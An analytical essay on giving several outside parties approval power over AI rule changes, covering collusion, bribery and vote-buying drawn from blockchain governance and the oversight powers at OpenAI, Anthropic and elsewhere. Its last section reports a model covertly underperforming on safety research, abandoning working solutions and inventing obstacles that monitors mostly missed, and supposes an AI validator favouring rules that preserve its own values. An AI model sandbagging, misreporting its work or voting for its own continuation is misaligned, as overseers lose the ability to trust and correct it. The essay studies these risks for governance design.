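Validators can also *trade approvals*. Suppose the safety lead and the trustee want to relax the pathogen filter, while the evaluator and the government institute want to let the assistant run code for public agencies without asking first. Each change has only two supporters, so both fail under a 3-of-5 rule. The trustee then offers to approve the code permission if the evaluator approves the filter change. Both changes now pass, although three of the five validators think each one is unsafe.

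*Tacit reciprocity* can have the same result without any agreement. Each validator lets through the changes its colleagues care about and expects them to do the same for it. EOS and Steem, two blockchains whose token holders elect 21 validators to run the network, may have had this problem. *Delegated Proof of Reputation* (2019) notes that the list of EOS validators hardly changed for a long time and refers to a "mutual voting scandal". *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) reports that Steem's 21 seats also changed hands slowly, and that money moved between most of the leading validators and the leading voters. Both patterns are consistent with reciprocity but don't prove it, since voters might have kept re-electing validators who did the job well.

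In a *hold-up*, a blocking group withholds approval from a change it considers safe until someone pays the group, like the approver who threatens to let the rules on AI chips expire. The group may also want something other than money. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes blockchain validators who reduce everyone's income, including their own, so that others leave. Similarly, three of the five validators could refuse every routine change until the other two resigned.

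Validators can still legitimately influence each other. The civil-society body might refuse the relaxed filter until the company tests it in Portuguese, which is the kind of bargaining the approval rule is meant to produce. Refusing until the company sponsors the body's annual conference would be extortion. It is harder to judge a refusal that lasts until the company adds an unrelated safeguard, such as one against political manipulation. The public might gain, but the eventual approval would not be evidence of whether the filter was safe.

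A reasonable test for collusion is whether a validator would vote differently without the side benefit, given the same evidence about the proposed change. Legislators would often fail this test, but few people object because legislators are mostly settling disputes between competing interests. Validators who trade votes on how an assistant should discuss politics are perhaps doing something similar. Trading votes on whether a filter stops dangerous answers is much worse, because the company and the public will treat the approvals as findings of fact.

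### The price of corruption

Suppose the five validators would sell their votes for 1, 2, 2, 10 and 10 units of money. A briber can pass a harmful change that all five would otherwise refuse by buying the k cheapest votes. The briber can block a good change that all five would otherwise approve by buying the n − k + 1 cheapest, which form a blocking group.

| Approval rule | Cost of passing a harmful change | Cost of blocking a good change |
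|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 25 |
| 2-of-5 | 3 | 15 |
| 3-of-5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4-of-5 | 15 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 25 | 1 |

A higher quorum makes it more expensive to buy enough votes to pass a change and cheaper to buy enough to block one. Raising the price of the cheapest validator makes both more expensive. Under a 3-of-5 rule, passing and blocking each take three votes. If secure funding raised the cheapest validator's price from 1 to 10, the minimum cost of three votes would rise from 5 to 14. Making one of the two expensive validators ten times as expensive would not change the cost of passing or blocking under that rule.

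The company would often pay less than the table shows, because it doesn't have to bribe its own safety lead. If the safety lead is one of the validators priced at 2, the company needs to spend only 3 units to pass a harmful change under 3-of-5, and 13 under 4-of-5. A briber also pays less if an honest validator approves the change by mistake.

Prices also depend on whether a validator thinks its vote will matter. Suppose the civil-society body asks for 10 units only because the harmful change would hurt the people it represents by that much. If it expects its vote to be decisive one time in five, selling the vote does those people only 2 units of harm on average. A briber can exploit this by recruiting more validators than necessary. If three approvals are enough and four validators have agreed to approve, none of the four can stop the change alone, so each has less reason to hold out for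 a high price.

*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on blockchain organisations, makes the same point about people with few votes, who may sell them cheaply because they have little influence and little to lose. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves within its model that the risk of systematic bribery rises as voting power becomes more dispersed. Adding validators to a panel may therefore raise the cost of corrupting it by less than the number of seats suggests. Fear for their reputation protects better here, because a corrupt vote can disgrace a validator whether or not the vote was decisive.

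### Bribes that the briber may never have to pay

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a cheaper method, which Buterin credits to Andrew Miller. It applies to a voting game in which people report whether a statement is true. Those who side with the majority receive a reward, P, and the rest receive nothing. The designers hope that each voter will report the truth because they expect the others to.

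Suppose the statement is false and P is 10. An attacker promises to pay 11 (P plus a small extra amount, epsilon) to everyone who votes "true", but only if the majority votes "false". A voter's income is then as follows.

| What most of the others vote | Income from voting "false" | Income from voting "true" |
|---|---|---|
| "False" | 10 | 11, paid by the attacker |
| "True" | 0 | 10 |

Voting "true" pays more in both rows. If the voters care only about money, they all vote "true", so the attacker's side wins and the attacker owes nothing.

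The argument holds only if voters believe the promise, so the attacker may have to lock up the money in advance. It also assumes that most voters put income above honesty and that no single voter can change the result. A commenter on DanielVarga's *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015) questioned whether taking the bribe is the best choice whatever the others do.

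In a small group, a bribery attack can fail and leave the attacker paying the bribes. Suppose the correct answer is "false", and three of five voters choose it while two take a bribe to choose "true". The three earn 10 each and the two earn 11 each. If one of the three switched, "true" would win and that voter would still earn 10. No voter can gain by switching, so the correct answer can win, and the attacker has to pay 22. Buterin considers this kind of split and expects it to collapse, because any voter who gains by leaning towards the bribe gains more by taking it outright. That seems right for a large anonymous crowd but less so for five institutions that know one another.

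The other replies mostly raise the attacker's costs. Voters could put down large deposits that they lose if they end up in the minority, so a bribe would have to exceed the deposit. A later round of voting could decide who deserved the reward in the current round, so the attacker would have to corrupt that later round too, and the one after it. Buterin points out that voters who expected the attacker to corrupt one distant round would have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in all the earlier ones.

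Someone who wants the truth to win could also make the opposite promise, of 11 to each person who votes "false" if "true" wins. Each voter would then earn most by being in the minority, and whoever's preferred answer lost would have to pay. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* also suggests that the plain voting game may have some resistance to the attack. Buterin allows that altruism may be enough in practice, since Bitcoin's method of agreeing on transactions has the same theoretical weakness and has survived.

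The five validators receive no reward for siding with the majority, which removes much of the danger of bribery. A briber could still promise to pay every validator who approves a change, but only if the change fails. A validator who was sure the change would fail might accept, but one whose vote might be decisive would risk passing a change it thought harmful and not being paid. This protection against bribery is another reason not to pay evaluators for agreeing with each other.

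### Provable votes and secret ballots

Most bribes work only if the buyer can check how the voter voted. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Daian, Kell, Miers and Juels, Hacking Distributed, 2018) lists three obstacles to vote-buying in ordinary elections. Buying votes is usually a crime, a secret ballot lets voters take the money and vote as they like, and voters cannot be sure the buyer will pay.

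Voting on a blockchain makes bribery easier because pseudonyms give some cover against prosecution, the votes are public, and a program can hold the bribe and release it automatically. Daian and colleagues wrote such a program for CarbonVote, a system that counted votes by the amount of ether behind them. Their program takes a voter's ether, casts a "yes" vote with it, and returns the ether with a share of the bribe once voting ends.

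Buyers of that kind leave a public record. Daian and colleagues imagined a *Dark DAO* that would hide it. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members vote on proposals that programs on a blockchain can carry out.) Members would run the buyer's software on processors with hardware attestation, so the buyer could check that it was running. The software would vote as instructed and could not steal members' funds, and nobody outside would know how many people had joined. The Dark DAO might wait to act until it controlled enough votes to win, so a failed attempt to gather them would leave no trace. The design depended on Intel licensing the software and on Intel's chips keeping data secret. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active Dark DAO in 2024, though researchers had published prototypes.

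A validator can use their signature on version 42 to prove to a briber that they approved it, because anyone can check the signature. Cryptographers call a voting system *receipt-free* if voters cannot prove afterwards how they voted. *Coercion resistance* is a stronger property that also protects voters from pressure before or during the vote. A threshold signature would be a step towards receipt-freeness because it does not show who approved. But validators could still show a briber their emails and minutes, and publishing the count would reveal every vote if all five approved or all five refused.

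Keeping votes secret also fails against a briber who pays only if the harmful change passes, because the briber can see whether it goes live without seeing any votes. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) distinguish *guided* bribes, which reward a participant for following instructions, from *effective* bribes, which depend on the attack succeeding. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a briber can promise money to exactly three validators if the change passes. If the other two reject it, each of the three knows that they would all lose their payment if any one of them voted against it.

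Even a bare count can help a briber when some votes weigh more than others, because it can reveal how individuals voted. In *B-Privacy*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025) give the example of Alice, who has 1.2 votes where everyone else has 1, so a total ending in .2 shows which side she chose. They were able to deduce a significant fraction of individual votes from the totals of 3,844 proposals in 31 DAOs. They measured privacy by the smallest bribe that would buy a given chance of winning. Adding random noise to the published totals, while always reporting the true winner, made bribery about 4.1 times as expensive where at least five voters would have had to switch to change the result. Noise helped much less where a few large voters dominated, and a panel of five is in a similar position.

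Secrecy would therefore give the five validators too little protection to justify losing the public record of their votes. Letting an independent investigator open secret votes would preserve some accountability, but it would also create a reason to bribe the investigator. Secret ballots are more useful in a body with hundreds of voters, where one person's vote is hard to infer from the total.

### Vote concentration and a takeover

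Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) provide most of the observed evidence on buying votes, because their records are public and money is at stake. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) examines 2,988 proposals from 216 DAOs between 2020 and 2024. On average, only 6.3 per cent of eligible votes were used, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in American public companies. The top tenth of voters held an average of 76.2 per cent of the voting power used on a proposal, and the largest voter alone held 37.5 per cent. These averages suggest that the top tenth typically decided proposals with about 5 per cent of all eligible votes. The sample covers mostly large DAOs and only the most-voted quarter of each one's proposals, so turnout on ordinary business may be even lower.

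When voting power is concentrated, fewer people have to collude. Many of the largest voters are *delegates*, who vote on behalf of other token holders, according to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest that delegates could be cheaper to bribe than owners, because they do not bear the loss if an attack destroys the token's value. The five validators are more like delegates than owners, since a weak filter would mostly harm other people.

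Open markets for votes already exist. Breckenridge and colleagues estimate the one around Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, at more than $250 million, and report that a service called LobbyFi controls 8 to 14 per cent of the votes on major Arbitrum proposals. Yet only 4 of the 28 incidents in Feichtinger and colleagues' survey involved bribery, while 14 involved an attacker who controlled the voting tokens. Attackers may find it simpler to buy or borrow tokens than to bribe their owners, or successful bribery may stay hidden.

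Compound, a lending service governed by holders of its COMP token, suffered a takeover in 2024. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, reconstructed it from the blockchain:

1. On 6 May, a large trader known as Humpy proposed moving 92,000 COMP from Compound's treasury to an outside wallet. Voters rejected this by 710,978 votes to 95,865.
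2. On 15 July, Humpy proposed sending the same amount to a program that the same wallet controlled. Voters rejected this too, by 578,664 to 118,530.
3. On 24 July came a third proposal, for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. It passed by 682,191 to 633,636. More than 80 per cent of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes.

The votes came from 29 addresses that together had held 853 COMP before 29 March. By late July they held about 682,000, most of it from exchanges and 118,089 borrowed from Compound. Apart from Humpy's, none of these addresses voted on any other proposal. The opponents who voted in May could have defeated the third proposal, but some probably assumed it would fail like the others.

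Nobody at Compound had the power to veto the result. The Defiant's *Compound Agrees to Distribute 30% of Reserves to COMP Stakers* reports that the proposal's opponents set a deadline of 29 July, after which they would use the Compound team's shared keys to install a new voting program and strip the attackers of their power. Humpy cancelled the proposal, and in return Compound agreed to share income with holders who locked up their tokens. This arrangement would benefit anyone who had just acquired a large number of tokens. In August, token holders voted 1,398,783 to 0 to create a power to veto malicious proposals.

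The records do not show whether the 29 addresses belonged to one person or several, so this may have been a purchase of votes rather than collusion. The settlement does look like a hold-up, since Compound made a concession unrelated to the merits of moving 499,000 COMP.

A veto might have prevented the collusion. Pahari and colleagues counted ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to force a proposal through. Five failed, all in organisations where a trusted party could cancel the proposal or decline to carry it out. In one of the five that succeeded, such a party existed but did not act.

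Validator seats cannot be bought on an exchange, so nobody could suddenly take over the five-party panel in this way. But its members could become less careful after refusing the same change twice, and the company could time a third attempt for a week when the most sceptical staff were away.

### Remedies

The usual remedies work against different forms of collusion, and none of them deals well with all four.

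| Remedy | Joint bribery | Traded approvals | Tacit reciprocity | Hold-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Strong if the draw is late or secret | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Rotation | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Penalties | Strong with proof of payment | Weak | None | Moderate |
| Rewards for reporting | Strong | Moderate | None | Moderate |
| Opposed interests | Moderate | None, or harmful | Moderate | Moderate |

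*Random selection* makes a briber guess whom to pay. Suppose a lottery draws five validators for each change from a pool of 15, and three of the five must approve. A briber who has bought three members of the pool has only a 2.2 per cent chance of having all three drawn, and would need to buy eight for a better than even chance. Trading favours also becomes risky, because the validator who owes a favour may not sit on the next panel.

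The lottery is much less useful if the briber learns who was drawn and still has time to bribe them. Validators need weeks to test a change, so their names would have to stay secret for weeks. The company could also keep resubmitting a change until it drew a friendly panel. Over 20 independent draws, the briber's chance would rise from 2.2 per cent to 36 per cent, so a resubmitted change should go back to the same panel.

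Chance can also distort an honest result. If eight of the 15 would refuse a change and seven would approve it, a random panel of five would approve it 43 per cent of the time. For many settings, Breckenridge and colleagues reject methods that count only a random sample of votes, because small electorates and close results make errors more likely. A pool of 15 would also be hard to fill for now because qualified evaluators are scarce.

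*Rotation* does not require a larger pool at any one time. It discourages validators from trading favours because a favour is worth less if the person who owes it will soon leave. If a validator would lose 3 units of reputation by approving a doubtful change and gain 5 from the return favour, the exchange makes sense only if the chance of repayment is above 60 per cent. But rotating individuals achieves little if their institutions keep the seats and continue to honour the favours. Rotation also does not deter a briber who needs only one vote in the near future.

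*Penalties* raise the price of every vote. If a validator who takes a bribe has a 25 per cent chance of paying a fine of 20 units, each validator's price in the earlier example rises by 5 units. Under 3-of-5, bribing enough validators to pass a change would cost 20 units instead of 5, as would bribing enough to block one. Unlike a higher quorum, penalties protect against both kinds of bribery.

A court or regulator, not the validators, should impose the fines, on evidence of a payment or a deal. Buterin observes in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) that an attack costs nothing if the attacker is large enough to succeed. Three corrupt validators who controlled the penalties could acquit one another and fine the two who refused to collude. Fining validators merely for voting against the majority would punish honest dissent and recreate the conditions for Buterin's conditional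 bribe.

*Rewards for reporting* make bribery more expensive with each additional validator the briber needs. Suppose the first validator to hand over evidence receives 20 units and immunity. A briber who needs three validators must offer each of them more than 20 to keep quiet, or over 60 in all, while the fund pays out only once. A validator and a friend could stage a bribe and split the reward. Fining the briber more than the reward would make this unprofitable, if somebody can collect the fine. Rewards do not help against tacit reciprocity, because nobody makes an offer that could be reported.

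Choosing validators with opposed interests makes it harder to find one inducement that suits three of them. A donation might tempt the civil-society body but would be of little use to a government institute. However, validators who care about different things also have more reason to trade votes. The trustee and the evaluator in the earlier example could swap votes because one cared more about the filter and the other about the code permission. Requiring written reasons for each vote would make such a swap harder to explain, especially if the filter had failed the evaluator's own safety tests.

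Fábrega and colleagues propose treating voters with closely aligned interests as a single bloc, whether or not they have agreed on anything. They estimate the blocs from voting records. With five validators, the divided votes are the informative ones, since competent validators will agree on most easy cases. If the trustee and the safety lead were on the same side in all of the last 20 divided votes, whoever appoints the next validator should probably treat them as a single bloc. AI validators might also coordinate with one another, a risk that researchers have hardly begun to study systematically, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026).

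A validator who withholds approval to extract money can always claim to be cautious, so the approval rule could require validators to state, with every refusal, what evidence would change their minds. If the company then produced that evidence and the validator asked for something else, the public record would at least show that the demand had changed.

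## Who could hold the keys

Each seat in the five-party example has candidates in the real world, and some of them already have a say over AI systems. Five tests help in comparing them:

- *knowledge*: whether the candidate can tell what a change will do;
- *independence*: whether it can decide without relying on the company for money, position or information;
- *speed*: whether it can decide before the delay does more harm than the change would;
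- *answerability*: whether the people the assistant affects can demand reasons from it or replace it;
- *resistance to pressure*: whether it can keep refusing when a refusal is expensive.

The candidates also differ in the powers they have now. A body may advise the people who decide, delay them, block their decision or remove them from office. If a body can block changes through a *power to halt*, they go ahead unless it steps in, but if it holds a key, they wait until it signs. Suppose a committee has time to examine one change in five and recognises 90 per cent of the harmful ones it examines. With a power to halt, it lets through 82 per cent of all harmful changes. With a key that it uses only after an examination, it lets through 2 per cent, but four out of five good changes have to wait.

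### OpenAI's advisory group and safety committee

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his stand-in then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The group is probably knowledgeable and fast, but its members work for the person they advise.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

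The committee can use this power to halt, but its approval isn't required in advance, so it has to notice a problem in time. The power also applies most clearly to model releases. OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025 was not a release, and a committee that meets occasionally might not hear of such an edit for weeks. The committee's authority over safety procedures would seem to let it demand advance notice of important edits, which would be a useful first step towards giving it a key.

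The committee is less independent than its position in a separate non-profit suggests. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, pointed out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote.

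The memorandum gives the committee some protection, because OpenAI cannot on its own amend an agreement with a state official. OpenAI could still ask for a change, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see it go back to the attorneys general for one if its structure got in the way of selling shares to the public.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic has concentrated on who chooses the decision-makers. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who hold no shares in the company, and Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before it began selling shares to the public in November 2026, describes a structure in which the trust elects and can remove four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold a special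 share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, which is enough to elect the other three.

The trust chooses four directors, but for one of those seats the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting. The committee can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, is a member of the committee. So the trust fills three seats freely, the founders fill three, and the seventh director casts the deciding vote when the two groups disagree. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

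The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. In October 2026, one of its four board seats was empty, so its appointees had three of the six votes. The blogger loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive broke ties under the certificate of incorporation then in force.

The balance may shift towards the trust over time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among public shareholders.

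It is harder to establish who can rewrite the trust's own powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described three routes, one of which let a supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. According to Fortune, a paper written before the share sale also warned that investors could end the trust this way. In October 2026 loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. If it is still there, who could use it depends largely on which votes count. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so no supermajority of that vote can form without them. Amazon and Google hold 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After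 the IPO* (2026), but their shares carry no general vote.

The trust has little direct power over Claude's rules. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the S-1 gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they do not approve adjustments to a filter. The trust's powers also do not include a vote on changes to Claude's constitution. The trust could replace directors who had tolerated a bad change, but the change would be in force while it did so. Law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer even to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

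One exception comes close to a two-key rule. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose the risk. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says more broadly that the trust can stop company decisions, which is true at least of these reports. The requirement makes sense because competitors' conduct is the most tempting excuse for loosening a rule. In the five-party example, the trustee agreed to relax the pathogen filter after hearing that a rival's product was less strict.

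The trust's record on knowledge is mixed. In October its four members were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees could make up for gaps in their knowledge by commissioning their own tests.

The trustees also answer to very few people. Zinner reports that they appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, and that their one-year terms can be renewed without limit. Anthropic says that its legal status as a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. According to Sharma, an outside shareholder can sue to enforce the trust agreement only after holding at least 10 per cent of the relevant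 voting shares for a year, and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation the company expected, that stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars. A patient whose hospital relies on Claude has no comparable right. The main account the public gets is Anthropic's annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the trust.

Commercial pressure on validators is considerable. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, or roughly $17 billion in an average 90 days. Sharma recommends that boards estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, because a safeguard that would cause a financial crisis would probably be abandoned the first time it was used. The same advice makes sense for validators, because a refusal costs less, and whoever refuses faces less pressure,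 if the company has already reserved money for a delay.

### Ethics boards and the Deployment Safety Board

Companies have also tried boards with outside members. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) identifies five choices in setting one up: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides (including whether its decisions bind the company) and its resources. Whether decisions are binding has mattered most in practice. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, voted eight to four against a trial of armed drones. The company announced a plan for armed drones in schools anyway. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations worked only because they embarrassed the company, and members can resign only once.

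A joint board between companies is closer to shared approval. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, created a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review their most capable models before either company released them. The board had expert members and a formal right to approve releases, but both companies wanted the products to launch.

Two episodes show how loosely the joint board worked. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied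 this and later confirmed it.

The first problem was about what the board had approved, and signatures on the hash of each feature's configuration would have settled that quickly. The second was that Microsoft's computers would run a model whether or not the board had approved it. A serving system that required signatures would have blocked the Bing test, provided that Microsoft had not controlled the check. Neither problem had much to do with the number of board members or their expertise.

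### Evaluators inside the companies

Organisations that test AI models have the knowledge that many boards lack, and in autumn 2026 they gained much better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

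OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators can advise and publish, but neither company has to wait for their approval. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits their access but not their power, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop. METR can only tell the public, and by then a loosened filter might have been in use for months.

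Publication is also less useful if the company can redact or delay the report. If an evaluator finds that a filter fails when users phrase a request in a particular way, the company has a good reason to keep that phrasing out of the report. But it could also use its right to redact to hide how serious the failure was. One solution would be to redact only the public version and send the full report to the other validators under a duty of confidence. This would let them see all the findings before they vote while keeping the company's secrets from competitors.

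An outside evaluator's independence depends partly on whether it could keep working if a company cut off its access. A company that dislikes a report might offer less access in the next agreement, even without censoring the report. METR works with both companies, so it has an alternative if one becomes difficult, but this also suggests that few organisations can do this work. If the same evaluator held a key at every large AI company, one flawed test method could lead to the same mistake at all of them.

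An evaluator can now report that a model is risky in some respects and safe in others without deciding whether the company should go ahead. If it became a validator and held a key, it would have to vote yes or no. Some evaluators may prefer to supply evidence and leave the vote to others, and they might be more candid if they did.

### Governments as overseers and customers

The advantage of a government institute over the other bodies is that voters can, at least indirectly, replace the people who run it. But institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with the companies and cannot stop the companies from changing their rules. The European Union has gone further. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. This power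 lets the Commission intervene after a model is released, but it does not require anyone to approve a new system prompt.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legislation that would let the US government block risky training and would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", and Stigler's theory lends that criticism some support. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest only if the whole industry does. A power to block training would not stop a company from relaxing a filter on a finished model.

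The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department shows what can happen when an overseer is also a customer. In early 2026 the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label associated with suppliers that might expose the armed forces to sabotage, and Anthropic sued.

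Here the government asked Anthropic to loosen its limits, and Anthropic refused. Giving a government institute a veto would not have protected the limits, because a veto only stops changes, and the institute's own government wanted this one. If the rules had required approval from other outside validators, Anthropic could have replied that it could not remove the limits by itself. That may be the most useful thing a quorum can do for a company under political pressure. But the government could then pressure the other validators, some of whom may rely on public money.

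The government institute should therefore not vote when its own state is the customer, and an institute from another country could vote in its place. Governments might object to foreign officials reviewing military uses. A company could respond by keeping those uses on a separate system with its own validators, but then the most dangerous uses would get the least public scrutiny.

Frazier has also raised a constitutional objection in the United States. The First Amendment restricts government control of speech, and a government that must approve an assistant's rules influences what the assistant tells millions of people. The objection is strongest for rules about political topics, such as the line that xAI added to Grok's prompt in July 2025, and weaker for a filter against instructions for making pathogens. Courts have not settled how far the objection reaches. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*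 (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Limiting the institute's vote to rules about dangerous abilities would avoid the most serious conflict and match such institutes' expertise. A company would probably also have weaker grounds for complaint if it gave the institute a vote voluntarily than if a statute required it to.

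### Courts, Meta's Oversight Board and the public

Judges are better protected from pressure than any other candidate. Ordinary courts can already block a company's conduct, but only if somebody sues and a law applies. A proposal published by Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, would create a court for AI constitutions.

Such a court would be best at questions of text and procedure, for example whether version 42 contradicted the published constitution, or whether the company had withheld test results from the validators. It would have no special ability to judge whether the relaxed filter was safe, and hearings and written arguments would be far too slow for weekly changes. If the company can amend the constitution without the court, it can also respond to an unwelcome ruling by changing the text. The court would therefore need the validators to control amendments, and the validators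 would need somebody to settle disputes about whether a change counted as a loosening.

Meta's Oversight Board is the nearest existing model. Since 2020 it has reviewed decisions to remove or leave up posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust, so the company cannot simply cut its budget after a ruling it dislikes. In an amendment to the trust agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2023), the platforms that fund the board state that they "intend to follow the Oversight Board’s individual content decisions".

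Meta's commitment to its Oversight Board covers individual decisions, but the board's policy recommendations are only advice. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The board had no power to stop this, and complained in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. At an AI company, an outside keyholder would need control over changes to the rules and would have little need to oversee individual answers. There are far too many answers to review one by one, and a single loosened rule can affect all of them.

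The people an assistant affects have so far had even less power. Anthropic, like OpenAI with its pilot studies, has consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans how an assistant should behave. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a constitution, which overlapped with its own by about half, and trained a small model on it. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and showed less social bias. Anthropic itself later chose one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to add to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

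Exercises like these work well for questions about values. It would make little sense to ask 1,000 people whether a filter setting will let through a synthesis route for a toxin, but they can say how many refused questions from nurses they would accept to prevent one dangerous answer. A panel drawn by lot could set that number once a year, and the civil-society body could apply it when voting. The body would then have a mandate that outsiders could check, rather than a general claim to speak for the public. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently has an equivalent seat for such a body, so someone would have to create one.

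### AI systems as validators

Test results quickly become too long for people to read in full. Suppose the relaxed filter lets through 3 dangerous answers in every 1,000, and the company supplies 10,000 answers. A person who reads 200 of them at random has a 45 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. An AI validator could read all 10,000 in minutes. If it recognised four in five dangerous answers, it would find about 24 of the roughly 30 in the set.

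Reading more answers does not help if the validator's blind spot covers the whole category, and language models make many of the same errors. Companies also tend to have the best models, so an AI validator may well run on a model built by the company it checks.

The model may also not try its best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they described it as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching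 models to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

Reviewing a rule change is different from that work, and an AI validator might have no such doubts about it. But the finding weakens the assumption that a model's performance on ordinary tests shows how well it will check safety rules. Somebody would have to test the model on reviewing rule changes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 16 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance, a tester would need about 490 items of each kind, and would have to repeat the comparison after every model update. When a change concerns the training of a model's successors, the model may also favour rules that preserve its own values.

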